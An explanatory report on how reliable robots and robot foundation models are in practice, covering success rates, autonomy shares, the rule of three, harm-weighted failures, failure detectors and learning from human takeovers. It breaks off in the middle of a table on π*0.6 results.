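Generalist's models address reliability and speed of learning. The company says that GEN-0, released in November 2025, improved predictably as it added data and computing power, a pattern AI researchers call a scaling law. If the pattern holds, companies can improve their models by collecting more recordings, which is a large part of why optimists expect the gap to close soon. However, a scaling law doesn't predict when robots will do a particular job dependably.

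GEN-1 followed in April 2026. Its pretraining used recordings from wearable devices and no robot data, and the company then added about an hour of robot data for each task. Generalist published these success rates:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist says average success rose from 64% to 99%. Those numbers match the averages of these three rows, so the claim seems to be based on three tasks that the company chose and tested itself. GEN-1 was also faster, folding a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0.

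Long runs without a failure add some support. GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row. If it had failed independently 1% of the time, the chance of such a run would be about 1 in 70 million, so its success rate on that job was probably well above 99%. A run of 86 folded T-shirts is weaker evidence, because a robot that failed 3% of the time would manage that about once in 14 tries, and the company could choose which runs to show. Generalist acknowledges that other tasks it attempted fell short of 99%, and that some jobs require a higher success rate than that.

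GEN-1 sometimes improvised in ways nobody had taught it, such as shaking a bag to settle its contents or reaching for a falling object. Improvising helps the robot recover from mishaps, but it also makes supervision harder because a person standing nearby can't easily predict what the robot will do. Generalist concedes that such behaviour can be a liability.

GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, can try a task immediately after a person records one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. The 99% figure does not apply to this model. Bai reports an average success rate of 59% across ten tasks, which rose to 83% after a brief round of training on five minutes of data per task. The model also combined two demonstrations, unzipping a pencil case and then taking out the money inside. Generalist says it didn't design the model to learn this way and can't fully explain why it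 does.

Assodigitale's *Generalist AI presenta GEN-1.5, il modello robotico che impara da una dimostrazione* (2026) adds that the tasks were single actions of a few seconds, such as working zips and lids, and that the company calls the performance modest. Letting staff teach a robot a new movement in ten seconds would still make a difference to a workshop, even if the movement needed checking.

The three companies tested different things, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the robots usually succeeded more than 90% of the time on practised tasks, and between 56% and 80% when the home, the robot body or the task was new. Goldberg's gap is a poor guide to how long progress will take, because none of these companies needed anything like 100,000 years of data to get this far. It still fairly explains why robots do worse on what they haven't practised.

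### Engineering first, then data

Goldberg describes a field split between roboticists who rely on physics, mathematics and models of the surroundings, and a newer camp that thinks data is enough. To avoid waiting a century for enough data, he wants to use the older methods to build robots that do one job well enough for customers to buy them. The robots then collect data as they work and improve by learning from it. His examples are Waymo's driverless cars and the parcel sorters of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded.

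Amazon's Vulcan shows how the combination can work, using learned vision together with paths that engineers calculated in advance. The weakness of Goldberg's plan is that each product mostly gathers data about its own job. The plan requires skills to transfer from one product to the next, so it would work better if the optimists' results hold up.

Companies can also sell a robot before it is finished by having people help it remotely. The start-up 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO, with US deliveries due to start in 2026. Market Business News reports that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and that owners can book remote experts to supervise it through unfamiliar tasks. If owners let 1X keep the recordings, the company would get data from many different homes, which a parcel sorter can't provide.

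### Forecasts

Goldberg said in September 2025 that humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive within ten years, and Brooks made a similar forecast that month. Goldberg also said that no robot could pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb. That claim was riskier, given how quickly robots completed household tasks whose designer had thought them too hard.

Optimists give much earlier dates. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in March 2025 that general-purpose humanoids were a few years away, and Elon Musk has claimed, according to The Robot Report, that robots would outperform human surgeons within five years. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that his median estimate for robots that could run a household by themselves was about 2030.

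These people's predictions differ, and most of them have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, and Musk's company Tesla is developing a humanoid. Levine's company sells the approach he expects to succeed, and Goldberg's sells the kind of robot he recommends.

Evidence since then has given more support to Levine's view. By September 2026, Figure had reported that video of people helped a humanoid make a stranger's bed, which one could reasonably have doubted a year earlier. But running a household involves hundreds of chores, many of them near children or hot pans, and Helix 2.5 failed 44% of its attempts at three chores. Repeating the test in 30 new homes each year would be a better guide to whether the 2030 date is realistic, with outsiders choosing the homes and adding chores that the developer had not trained the robot to do.

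## How success rates translate into the need for people

A robot that fails 44% of its chores, as Figure's did in unfamiliar homes, clearly needs people to finish them. The need for people is harder to judge at 99%, the success rate Generalist reports for GEN-1 on practised jobs. It depends on how many attempts the robot makes in an hour, whether one mistake spoils the rest of the job, how many mistakes the robot repairs by itself, and how much damage the unrepaired ones cause.

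### From one step to a whole job

Suppose a job has *n* steps, the robot succeeds at each with probability *p*, and a single failed step ruins the job. If the steps are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the others, the chance of completing the job is

P(job succeeds) = *p*ⁿ

A robot that succeeds at each step of a 20-step job 99% of the time will complete the whole job 82% of the time, because 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. If it succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time, it will complete the job 98% of the time. To complete 99% of such jobs, it needs a success rate of about 99.95% per step.

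Repairing mistakes has the same effect as making fewer of them. If a step fails with probability *f* and the robot catches and repairs a share *r* of its failures, the step stays failed with probability *f*(1 − *r*). A robot that fails at 1% of steps but repairs nine failures in ten leaves 0.1% unrepaired, so it finishes as many 20-step jobs as a robot that fails at 0.1% of steps and repairs none. Repairing failures may be easier than preventing them, since a robot can pick up a dropped towel without knowing why it fell, but it can't undo a failure such as dropping a glass that shatters.

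| Success rate per step or pick | Success rate for a 20-step job | Average time between failures at 600 picks an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 98% | 100 minutes |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 16 hours 40 minutes |

Multiplying success rates overstates the problem in jobs where one mistake doesn't cause others. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time at folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans. At 95%, a load of 20 T-shirts would come out perfect only 36% of the time, but on average only one shirt would need refolding. Rivière and Denain suggest that a $20,000 home robot could find a large market if it handled laundry and cleaning with better than 90% reliability. At 90% reliability, a warehouse robot making 600 picks an hour would fail about 60 times an hour,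 which would be far too many failures for that job.

The assumption that steps fail independently is also more convenient than accurate. A robot might never fail in nine kitchens out of ten but fail 10% of its steps in the tenth, where the light is poor. Its average success rate would still be 99% per step. It would complete 91% of its 20-step jobs overall, more than the 82% the formula predicts, but only 12% in the poorly lit kitchen. The owner of that kitchen would need help with almost every job, while the other nine owners would need none. Mistakes can also carry over from one step to the next, as when a plate left crooked in the rack blocks the next one.

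### Mean time between assists

Warehouse managers care more about how often someone has to walk over to the robot than about the odds of a perfect job. They measure this as mean time between assists, the average operating time before a robot fails or needs a person. In the simplest case, this is the time per attempt divided by the failure rate. A robot that makes 600 picks an hour takes 6 seconds per pick, so with a 1% failure rate it runs for an average of 6 ÷ 0.01 = 600 seconds, or 10 minutes, between assists.

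A slow robot does well on this measure. If it took a minute over each pick and still failed 1% of the time, it would run for 100 minutes between assists while doing a tenth of the work. Arkhangelskiy shows that the time limit for an attempt matters too. He calculates the measure as the average time per item, capped at the limit, divided by the share of items the robot hasn't placed by then. A longer limit gives the robot more chances to recover before anyone steps in, so the time between assists goes up and the number of items per hour goes down. Either figure is hard to interpret without the other. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a presentation by the developer of the PhAIL picking test, put the time between assists on that test at about four minutes.

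Companies often publish how much the rate of calls for help has changed, but not the rate itself. Fortune (2026) reports that after the warehouse robotics company Nomagic introduced a VLA, its robots got stuck and called for help roughly half as often in live operations. Halving the rate doubles the time between calls, but that could mean going from 10 minutes to 20 or from 10 hours to 20. One customer, the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron, now runs what its owner calls autonomous shifts through nights and Sundays. These shifts suggest that the robots don't need someone every few minutes, though they would still be possible with someone on call elsewhere.

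### Weave and Ultra: what autonomy figures count

Another common measure is the autonomy share, the percentage of operating time in which no person controls the robot. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its π0.6 model in paid work. Weave builds home robots and also runs them in businesses around San Francisco, where they fold customers' laundry. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. Both companies have remote staff who take over when a robot has difficulty.

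Weave measured autonomy as a percentage of total time and found that π0.6 did significantly better than the older π0.5. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), a secondary source, gives the figure as 92%. At that rate, a person would have control for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Weave also counted interventions per full load of laundry, which fell by half when Physical Intelligence included Weave's recordings in the model's pretraining. Sequences of two or more consecutive missed grasps fell by 42%.

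Weave's specialists step in to make the final folds presentable, so the share of work the robot does on its own depends partly on how neat a fold has to be. A laundry that accepted crooked sleeves would record a higher share with the same robot.

Ultra reports that its robot packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, but doesn't define the percentage. If it is a share of time, as it is at Weave, a person controlled the robot for about 17 minutes in eight hours. RoboHorizon gives the packing rate as 165 items an hour, or 1,320 in eight hours, so if the percentage is a share of items, 48 items needed a person, which is one every 10 minutes.

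Even the share of time a robot spends under human control doesn't show how the work was spread. Seventeen minutes could be one long rescue, which someone could fit around another job, or a hundred rescues of ten seconds each, which would require a person who was always ready to take over. A company could also count the time a robot spends waiting for a free operator as autonomous, since nobody is controlling it then. And the share leaves out other human work, such as a warehouse worker refilling the supply of boxes.

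Despite these gaps, the accounts describe robots packing real orders and folding customers' clothes, which most published results do not. Ultra also uses its staff's interventions to train the next model, so it has a reason to keep people involved for some time after the robots can mostly work without help.

### Clean runs and the rule of three

The start-up Dyna Robotics reports that its robot, a pair of fixed arms, folded napkins for 24 hours with no interventions. The robot took cloth napkins from a stack, folded each one four times and put it in a bin. It folded more than 850, with a success rate of 99.4%, at 60% of human speed, according to *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025). Because it didn't stop, it did as much in a day as a person would in about 14 hours. Robotics and Automation News (2025) had earlier reported more than 700 napkins, with a similar success rate.

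A robot can run without human intervention and still make mistakes. At a 99.4% success rate, about five of the 850 napkins came out wrong, and the robot kept going. That is acceptable for napkins because someone can remove the bad ones later, but on a production line, a faulty part might jam the next machine.

It is also tempting to read "no interventions in 24 hours" as "no interventions needed". A standard piece of statistics, the rule of three, shows how far such a record can be trusted. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

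(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run of *n* trials without a failure would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they had not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure, and recommended it for more than 30 cases.

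The rule works for time as well as for trials. If a robot runs for 24 hours with no interventions, the upper bound on its intervention rate is three per 24 hours, or one every eight hours. Dyna's run is therefore consistent with a robot that needs a person once a shift. GEN-1's 1,800 blocks packed in a row are stronger evidence, since they put the upper bound at one failure in 600 blocks.

Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. A warehouse robot making 600 picks an hour could do that in 50 hours. A household robot that made tea twice a day would need 41 years, although 1,000 of these robots together would need 15 days. If there is one failure, the test takes about 47,000 attempts instead.

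These numbers are minimums, because they assume independent trials and an honest selection of runs. Items in the same run share their lighting and starting positions, so treating each item as a separate trial would make the result look more precise than it is. Arkhangelskiy therefore treats the whole run as the unit when he calculates uncertainty. By that standard, Dyna's 850 napkins amount to one long trial on one task. If a company tries several times and publishes only the best attempt, the bound means little.

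Results from work for customers are harder to cherry-pick. Rivière and Denain report that a Dyna robot at a commercial laundry folded more than 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and that 99% passed the quality check. About 2,000 towels therefore failed, or roughly 22 a day. heise, a German technology site, reports that Dyna's robots run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries. Neither figure measures how often staff had to help, but the towel results are better evidence than the napkin results that the robot is useful.

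Figure's longest run was bigger but more artificial. In May 2026, the company livestreamed its humanoids placing packages barcode-down on a conveyor belt, in a run planned to last eight hours. Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026) gives the company's count after 200 hours as about 249,560 packages, with no teleoperation. According to techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours*, the belt ran in a loop inside Figure's own building, so the robots handled the same packages repeatedly.

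Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that the roboticist Ayanna Howard saw the robots place packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and knock one off the conveyor. She was impressed by the length of the run but thought the machines looked more like a "science project" than systems ready for a logistics centre. The packages in the demonstration moved in a loop, so a wrongly placed one came round again. In a warehouse, the scanner might miss it and someone would have to find it. At Figure's pace of about 1,250 packages an hour, a 1% error rate would produce 12 or 13 such packages an hour.

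Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* describes how a stuck robot could reset itself, while one with a hardware or software problem could leave for maintenance and let another take over. As a group, the robots kept the line moving for 200 hours without anyone steering them, but the average time before any one robot needed a technician could have been much shorter.

### How often a robot fails and how much harm it does

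A success rate counts a creased napkin and a scalded child as one failure each. To compare the need for people across jobs, one has to multiply the rate of failure by the harm:

expected harm per hour = failures per hour × average harm per failure

A kitchen robot that fails once a month may be much worse than a picking robot that fails six times an hour, if the kitchen failure involves boiling water and the picking failures only take up a few minutes of staff time. Severe failures also need to be counted separately, because an average can hide them. If 999 failures in 1,000 leave a sock on the floor and the other one injures somebody, the average failure will seem mild.

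Showing that a robot rarely injures people takes far more evidence than measuring how often it completes a task, because injuries are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a robot injures someone less than once in a million hours, a developer needs about three million hours without an injury, by the rule of three. One robot running nonstop would need 342 years, and a fleet of 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day would need 150 days. A few weeks of trials before launch can't provide that many hours, so the robots must either accumulate them at work, with people watching or protections in place, or do jobs in which they can't seriously hurt anyone.

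Surgery is the clearest case in which the risk of harm keeps a person in control. Ajay Kulkarni, who heads the database company Tiger Data, writes in Automation World's *The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival* that surgeons still control every movement of the da Vinci robots in clinical use, although researchers have trained one to suture on its own. He concludes that reliability, not intelligence, is holding back surgical robots. The two are harder to separate than he suggests, because choosing the right correction when tissue tears takes both. Still, a robot that folded shirts as well as the gallbladder robot operated would probably be on sale already, because its mistakes would do less harm.

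Engineers can reduce harm without reducing failures. Kulkarni describes how Spot, a four-legged inspection robot from Boston Dynamics, stopped when conditions got worse, recorded the obstruction and contacted a person. Nothing broke, but the stop still lowers the robot's mean time between assists because someone had to respond. A developer could raise that figure by making the robot less likely to stop, and buyers who judge robots only by how rarely they call for help would then reward the developer for a riskier robot.

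### Epoch AI's survey of 14 tasks

In February 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a survey by Rivière and Denain of which jobs robots can do alone. They judged the best available robot on each of 14 tasks for reliability, speed, cost and ability to handle new objects and places, then assigned it one of five levels of readiness.

| Level | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
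| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Robots have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the work in limited areas or conditions | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
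| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially and have proved their economic value | Picking varied items in a warehouse, navigating underwater |

All three navigation tasks reached at least the pilot stage, while none of the six household tasks did. Rivière and Denain conclude that autonomy works where the surroundings are controlled or forgiving. A warehouse is controlled, because its owner can design it around the robot. The open sea is uncontrolled but forgiving, because a vehicle that drifts slightly off course can correct itself. An error of 10 centimetres has no consequences when a robot is crossing a room, but it does when the robot is reaching for a glass.

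That explanation fits the arithmetic. In a forgiving place, most errors never become failures, and the robot has time to correct the rest. Conditions vary less in a controlled place, so the robot encounters fewer situations like the dark kitchen.

The levels are a rougher guide to how much human help the robots get. Rivière and Denain found no published reliability figures for their underwater example and inferred a rate well above 99% from years of commercial use. But customers can keep using a robot that needs regular help if the help is cheap. The survey mentions cleaning robots from Loki Robotics that have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, with teleoperators handling many of the unusual cases. Amazon's Vulcan also counts as a production system, although in early 2025 it left people to handle more than a quarter of the requests that reached it.

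The survey also rates the best robot on each task, and that robot usually does nothing else. Dyna folds laundry for customers, but the survey still rates laundry folding no higher than the laboratory level, because those customers send uniform towels and napkins instead of mixed clothes. No robot can do all 14 tasks at the levels in the table.

In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) checked 324 general robot models against 149 criteria they had drawn up for industrial use, including safety, response time, perception and the cost of integration. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they tended to be strong in one area and weak in the others. The researchers used a language model to make most of the 48,276 judgements and set it to be conservative, so the scores may understate what some models can do. Two of the three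 researchers work for Siemens, which sells conventional factory automation. Still, their finding helps explain why a high success rate in a company's test doesn't necessarily mean a robot can work unattended in a factory.

### Machines that work without live supervision

Some machines already work for hours with nobody watching them. Rivière and Denain describe Hydrus, a $45,000 underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and the seabed at depths of up to 300 metres. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a person would usually need a cable to steer such a vehicle continuously. In remote mines, thousands of driverless trucks from Caterpillar and Komatsu haul material day and night with minimal human oversight.

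Signals between Earth and Mars take minutes to arrive, so people can't steer robots there in real time. The Ingenuity helicopter completed 72 flights by itself. The Perseverance rover picks its own path over the terrain and can select rocks to study. If the rover slid towards a ditch, an operator on Earth would not see it until minutes later, too late to intervene.

Like robot vacuums and Vulcan, these machines are counterexamples to the strong form of the claim about oversight. They also show that engineers can manage without live supervision when they have no choice, which is some evidence that supervision elsewhere is partly a habit or a convenience. Rover operators on Earth still program each day's work, though, and someone decides where Hydrus will dive and collects it afterwards.

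The machines also have an easier job than a kitchen robot because they mostly move through space without handling anything delicate. When they fail, the loss falls mainly on their owners. A mine can keep people off its haul roads, and no bystander was near Ingenuity when a rough landing left it unable to fly again. Ingenuity could only fly unsupervised, so even a substantial risk of losing it was worth taking. A family has less reason to risk leaving a robot alone with a kettle, because it can make the tea itself.

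Machines that handle material are starting to work in a similar way. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows a wheel loader in Utah scooping material into a dump truck on a commercial job with no operator inside, though someone may have been watching remotely. Most of the robots in the same announcement ran their models over the internet, and some customers had trouble with their connections. If a site's connection drops, every robot there that depends on it can lose both its policy and its remote helper at once.

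## How a robot recognises trouble, asks for help and learns from the correction

One person can oversee a dozen robots only if each robot works unaided until it needs help and then asks for it. This arrangement, oversight by exception, depends on how well a robot can detect that it is failing or about to fail. It has to ask often enough that customers aren't left to find its mistakes, but not so often that it saves no work.

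### When a robot can call

Before it moves, a robot can ask about anything unclear in its instructions. If someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, it can take a few seconds to ask which one before touching either. But it may not detect a problem with its plan to lift a wet cup until the cup slips.

While the robot moves, a separate program can monitor the policy for signs of trouble, such as a gripper that has stopped making progress or planned movements that keep changing. The program can detect that the cup is slipping, but the alarm helps only if it comes early enough to allow a response.

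The robot can check the result afterwards, as Amazon's Vulcan does when it uses a pressure sensor to tell whether its suction cup has sealed. Late checks tend to be more accurate because a finished fold is easier to judge than half a fold. They suit tasks the robot can redo, such as folding laundry, but they come too late if it has dropped a glass.

Whenever it calls, the robot also has to wait for the answer. The language models in the butter-delivery test were bad at waiting.

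### Missed calls and needless calls

Suppose an attempt will fail with probability *p* unless someone helps, a failure costs *M*, and a call costs *C*. If the call reliably prevents the failure, it is worth making when

*pM* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*M*

If a call takes one minute of an operator's time and a failure takes 20 minutes to clean up, the robot should call whenever the risk of failure is above 5%. If the failure could scald a child, it should call at a far lower risk. A robot that applies one threshold to every job will therefore call too often when the stakes are low, as with picking up socks, or too rarely when they are high, as with handling a kettle.

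The number of needless calls also depends on how good the robot already is. Take a detector that catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successful attempts. In 1,000 attempts, it would produce these results:

| Robot's failure rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 396 | 56 | 88% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
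| 0.1% | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |

This detector would be useful to a robot that fails 44% of its chores, as Figure's did in unfamiliar homes. On a warehouse robot that makes 600 picks an hour and fails at 1% of them, it would call the operator about 65 times an hour to catch five of the six failures. The operator would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. A robot that fails less often therefore needs a detector with a much lower false-alarm rate, not far above the robot's failure rate.

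### KnowNo

A language model that plans for a robot can rate its own options, but the ratings are unreliable because such models are often confident when they are wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method that uses these unreliable ratings to decide when the robot should ask for help. It relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a cut-off based on past cases with known answers.

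The language model proposes up to four next steps for a scene, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives the options ratings that add up to 1. To calibrate the system, people mark the correct option in each of a set of scenes. A scene's score is 1 minus the model's rating of the correct option, so a high score means the model did badly.

With *N* calibration scenes and a target error rate of ε, the cut-off is the score in position

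⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

when the scores are in order from smallest to largest (the brackets mean "round up"). For 99 scenes and a 10% target, this is 100 × 0.9, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.7. The robot then keeps every option with a rating of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

Suppose someone asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave. The model rates the plastic bowl at 0.55, the metal bowl at 0.35 and everything else at 0.10. Two options pass the cut-off, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the plastic bowl had scored 0.85, it would have been the only option to pass, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

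The rule works because, if the new scene comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90 places, in which case the correct option is on the robot's list. This holds even if the model's ratings are poor, but then more options stay on the list and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main language model with GPT-3.5 in the kitchen test described below, the robot's planner still chose correctly 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

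For jobs with several steps, Ren and colleagues score the whole sequence by its worst step, so that the guarantee covers the complete plan. They also correct for luck in the choice of calibration scenes. With only 99 scenes and a target success rate of 90%, there is about a 1% chance that the true rate is below 82%. They therefore use 400 scenes and a slightly stricter cut-off, so that the target rate holds with 99% probability.

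In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly hidden preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of the trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help in 92% of them. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot with a target of 85% chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a household robot would presumably ask less. Still, both robots asked for help in most cases, not only in exceptional ones.

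The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, although 87% of its plans were right. The gap presumably comes from mistakes in seeing and handling objects. KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover these mistakes, because it assumes that the text description of the scene is correct and that the robot can carry out any step it chooses. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly.

### Why an unfamiliar home breaks the guarantee

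The argument about ranks requires the new scenes and the calibration scenes to be independent draws from the same distribution. If the calibration scenes come from an office kitchen in California, scenes from a family kitchen in Naples don't meet that condition, because the containers, habits and names for things are different.

If 30% of scenes in the new home scored above 0.7, the robot would leave the correct option off its list 30% of the time, instead of the promised 10%. Sometimes the only option left would be wrong, and the robot would carry it out without asking. Nothing in the calculation would show that the home is unusual, so the guarantee would fail without any outward sign.

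An owner could recalibrate the robot at home. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its own examples by asking people what they really want. Labelling 400 examples took the researchers about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones, which some buyers might accept. The owner would have to repeat the work after moving house, having a baby or buying new pans.

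Even in a familiar home, the 90% is an average over all scenes, so results can be much worse in particular conditions, such as when guests are staying. Strict targets also need a lot of labelled data. With *N* labelled scenes, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee without the robot asking for help every time is 1/(*N* + 1). To guarantee an error rate of one in 10,000, someone would have to label 9,999 scenes, which would take about 37 hours at the single-step pace.

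### Failure detectors for VLAs

KnowNo checks a plan written in words, so it can't detect a loosening grip. To catch failures like this, researchers have built detectors that monitor a VLA as it runs. *SAFE* (2025) relies on the finding that when a VLA is failing, the numbers inside its network tend to move into the same region, whatever the task. A small network takes those numbers and outputs a failure score in under a millisecond.

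To test whether this carries over to new tasks, the researchers left some tasks out of the detector's training. They then measured how often it scored a failed run higher than a successful one, which would happen 50% of the time with random scores. On the unfamiliar tasks, the better version averaged 78% across four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, compared with 74% for the best earlier method. A warehouse would need much higher accuracy.

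The detector uses successful runs to set its alarm threshold by conformal prediction, as does *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026). In both cases, if new runs resemble the calibration runs, at most a chosen share of successful runs will trigger a false alarm. This guarantee doesn't limit missed failures, since even a detector that never raised an alarm would meet it.

Collecting failures to train a detector is expensive and sometimes dangerous. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking whether the policy's internal values are far from any its training data produced, and whether its consecutive plans disagree. A VLA plans a block of movements but carries out only the first part before planning again, so consecutive plans overlap and can be compared. Neither sign of trouble is enough alone, because a policy's plans can be smooth and consistent but wrong.

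The combined detector was tested on six real tasks, with about 80 runs of each policy. Its score was the area under a curve that plots the share of alarms that were real against the share of failures caught, where 1 is perfect. On a kitchen task with a policy called X-VLA, it scored 1.00. On a task with cups, it scored 0.93 with X-VLA but only 0.63 with π0.5. A company would therefore have to retest a detector whenever it changed the policy, even if the job stayed the same.

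Timing is harder to get right than detection. The training method in *SAFE* labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the normal part before anything went wrong. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) show examples where this makes the alarm come too early or too late. They instead mark the exact moment when each run goes wrong, which requires someone to inspect the recording frame by frame. To limit this work, they first train the detector on signs that can be identified automatically, such as frozen or erratic movements, and then ask people to label only the runs for which the detector's predictions are most uncertain.

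The most ambitious recent detector tries to limit both kinds of mistake. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, train theirs on the moments before a failure and leave out what follows. They then choose an alarm threshold so that, with high probability,

false-alarm rate ≤ α and early-detection rate ≥ β

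where the user sets α and β. They repeated the experiment many times, and whenever the method certified a threshold, both limits held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of those repeats, depending on the test. For earlier detectors, the figure was 0–21%. This is direct evidence that statistical guarantees weaken when a robot leaves the conditions in which people calibrated it, and also that better methods can save part of them.

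An alarm counts as early in this test if it comes no later than the failure, so a detector could meet the target with no warning time. That may be enough to trigger an automatic stop, but a remote operator needs several seconds to look at the scene and take over. In one real-robot example in *SAFE*, the alarm came after the policy had frozen, and in another it came after the object had slipped out of the gripper. A late alarm still lets someone help a frozen robot, but for fast accidents, such as a falling glass, these detectors are better thought of as a way to call someone to deal with the aftermath.

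A robot's call for help can go to an automatic system instead of a person. The detector that Podolinsky and colleagues built also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a bad placement, and they used its alarms to trigger automatic corrections on real robots. They report that this can raise success rates. If it works reliably, people will receive fewer calls, but those calls will be about problems that neither the policy nor the automatic correction could handle.

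### DAgger and learning from takeovers

When a person steps in, the policy can learn from the recording how to handle a situation it got wrong. Such recordings are valuable because ordinary demonstrations rarely contain these situations, since an expert who never misses the bowl gives no example of how to recover from a miss.

The damage from this gap grows quickly with the length of the job. Suppose a policy has a probability ε of drifting into an unfamiliar situation at each step and never recovers. Over *T* steps, it will spend about ε*T*²/2 steps off course on average. If it recovered after a single bad step, the total would be about ε*T*. For 100 steps and a drift rate of 0.1%, that is about 5 bad steps without recovery, compared with 0.1 with it.

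In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, and an expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct action. The researchers add these examples to the training set, retrain the policy and repeat the process. The training data therefore includes the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. But people find it awkward to specify the right joint movements for a robot arm they are not controlling.

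Later versions let the expert take control instead. In the human-gated version, HG-DAgger, a person decides when to take over. The person can use judgement that no detector has, but must watch constantly. In robot-gated versions, the robot decides when to hand over. Seligmann and colleagues mention one that trains several copies of a policy and calls the expert when the copies disagree. Robot gating frees the person to do something else, but it brings back the problem of missed and needless calls. It also skews the training data, because the robot never receives corrections for mistakes it doesn't detect.

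HIL-SERL, a method Berkeley researchers published in 2024, combines takeovers with reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and receives a reward when it succeeds. The robot practises on real parts while a person stands by with a hand controller, and a program trained on labelled images judges whether each attempt worked. The researchers trained a separate policy for each task and reported near-perfect success, typically after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice per task, on jobs such as plugging memory modules into a motherboard. On average, the robots succeeded about twice as often as robots using policies that only imitated people, and worked 1.8 times as fast. Takeovers became rarer as training went on, but someone had to be available throughout, so the practice time is also a fair estimate of how much of a person's time each task took.

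### π\*0.6

Physical Intelligence applied a similar idea to a large VLA and to jobs that last several minutes. In *π\*0.6* (2025), Amin, Aniceto and colleagues describe RECAP, a method that learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and takeovers. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, then learns to predict how many steps remain until the job is done, with a large penalty for failed attempts.

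The method uses these predictions to grade each movement. It compares the predicted number of steps remaining now with the prediction 50 steps later, which is one second on these robots:

advantage = steps left now − steps left after 50 steps − 50

If the prediction falls from 300 to 230, the robot has saved 20 steps and the advantage is +20. If the robot drops a sleeve and the prediction rises to 320, the advantage is −70. The better movements, usually about the top 40% in each round, get the label "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on all of them, using the mistakes as examples of what not to do, and then runs with the label set to positive.

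A person's corrections always get the positive label, which assumes that experts always correct well. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that experts don't. Takeovers disrupt the work, vary in quality, and can't be used to teach subtler things such as speed. Amin and colleagues found corrections most useful for large mistakes.

| Task | Attempts by the robot alone | Attempts with corrections | Reported gain |
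|---|---|---|---|
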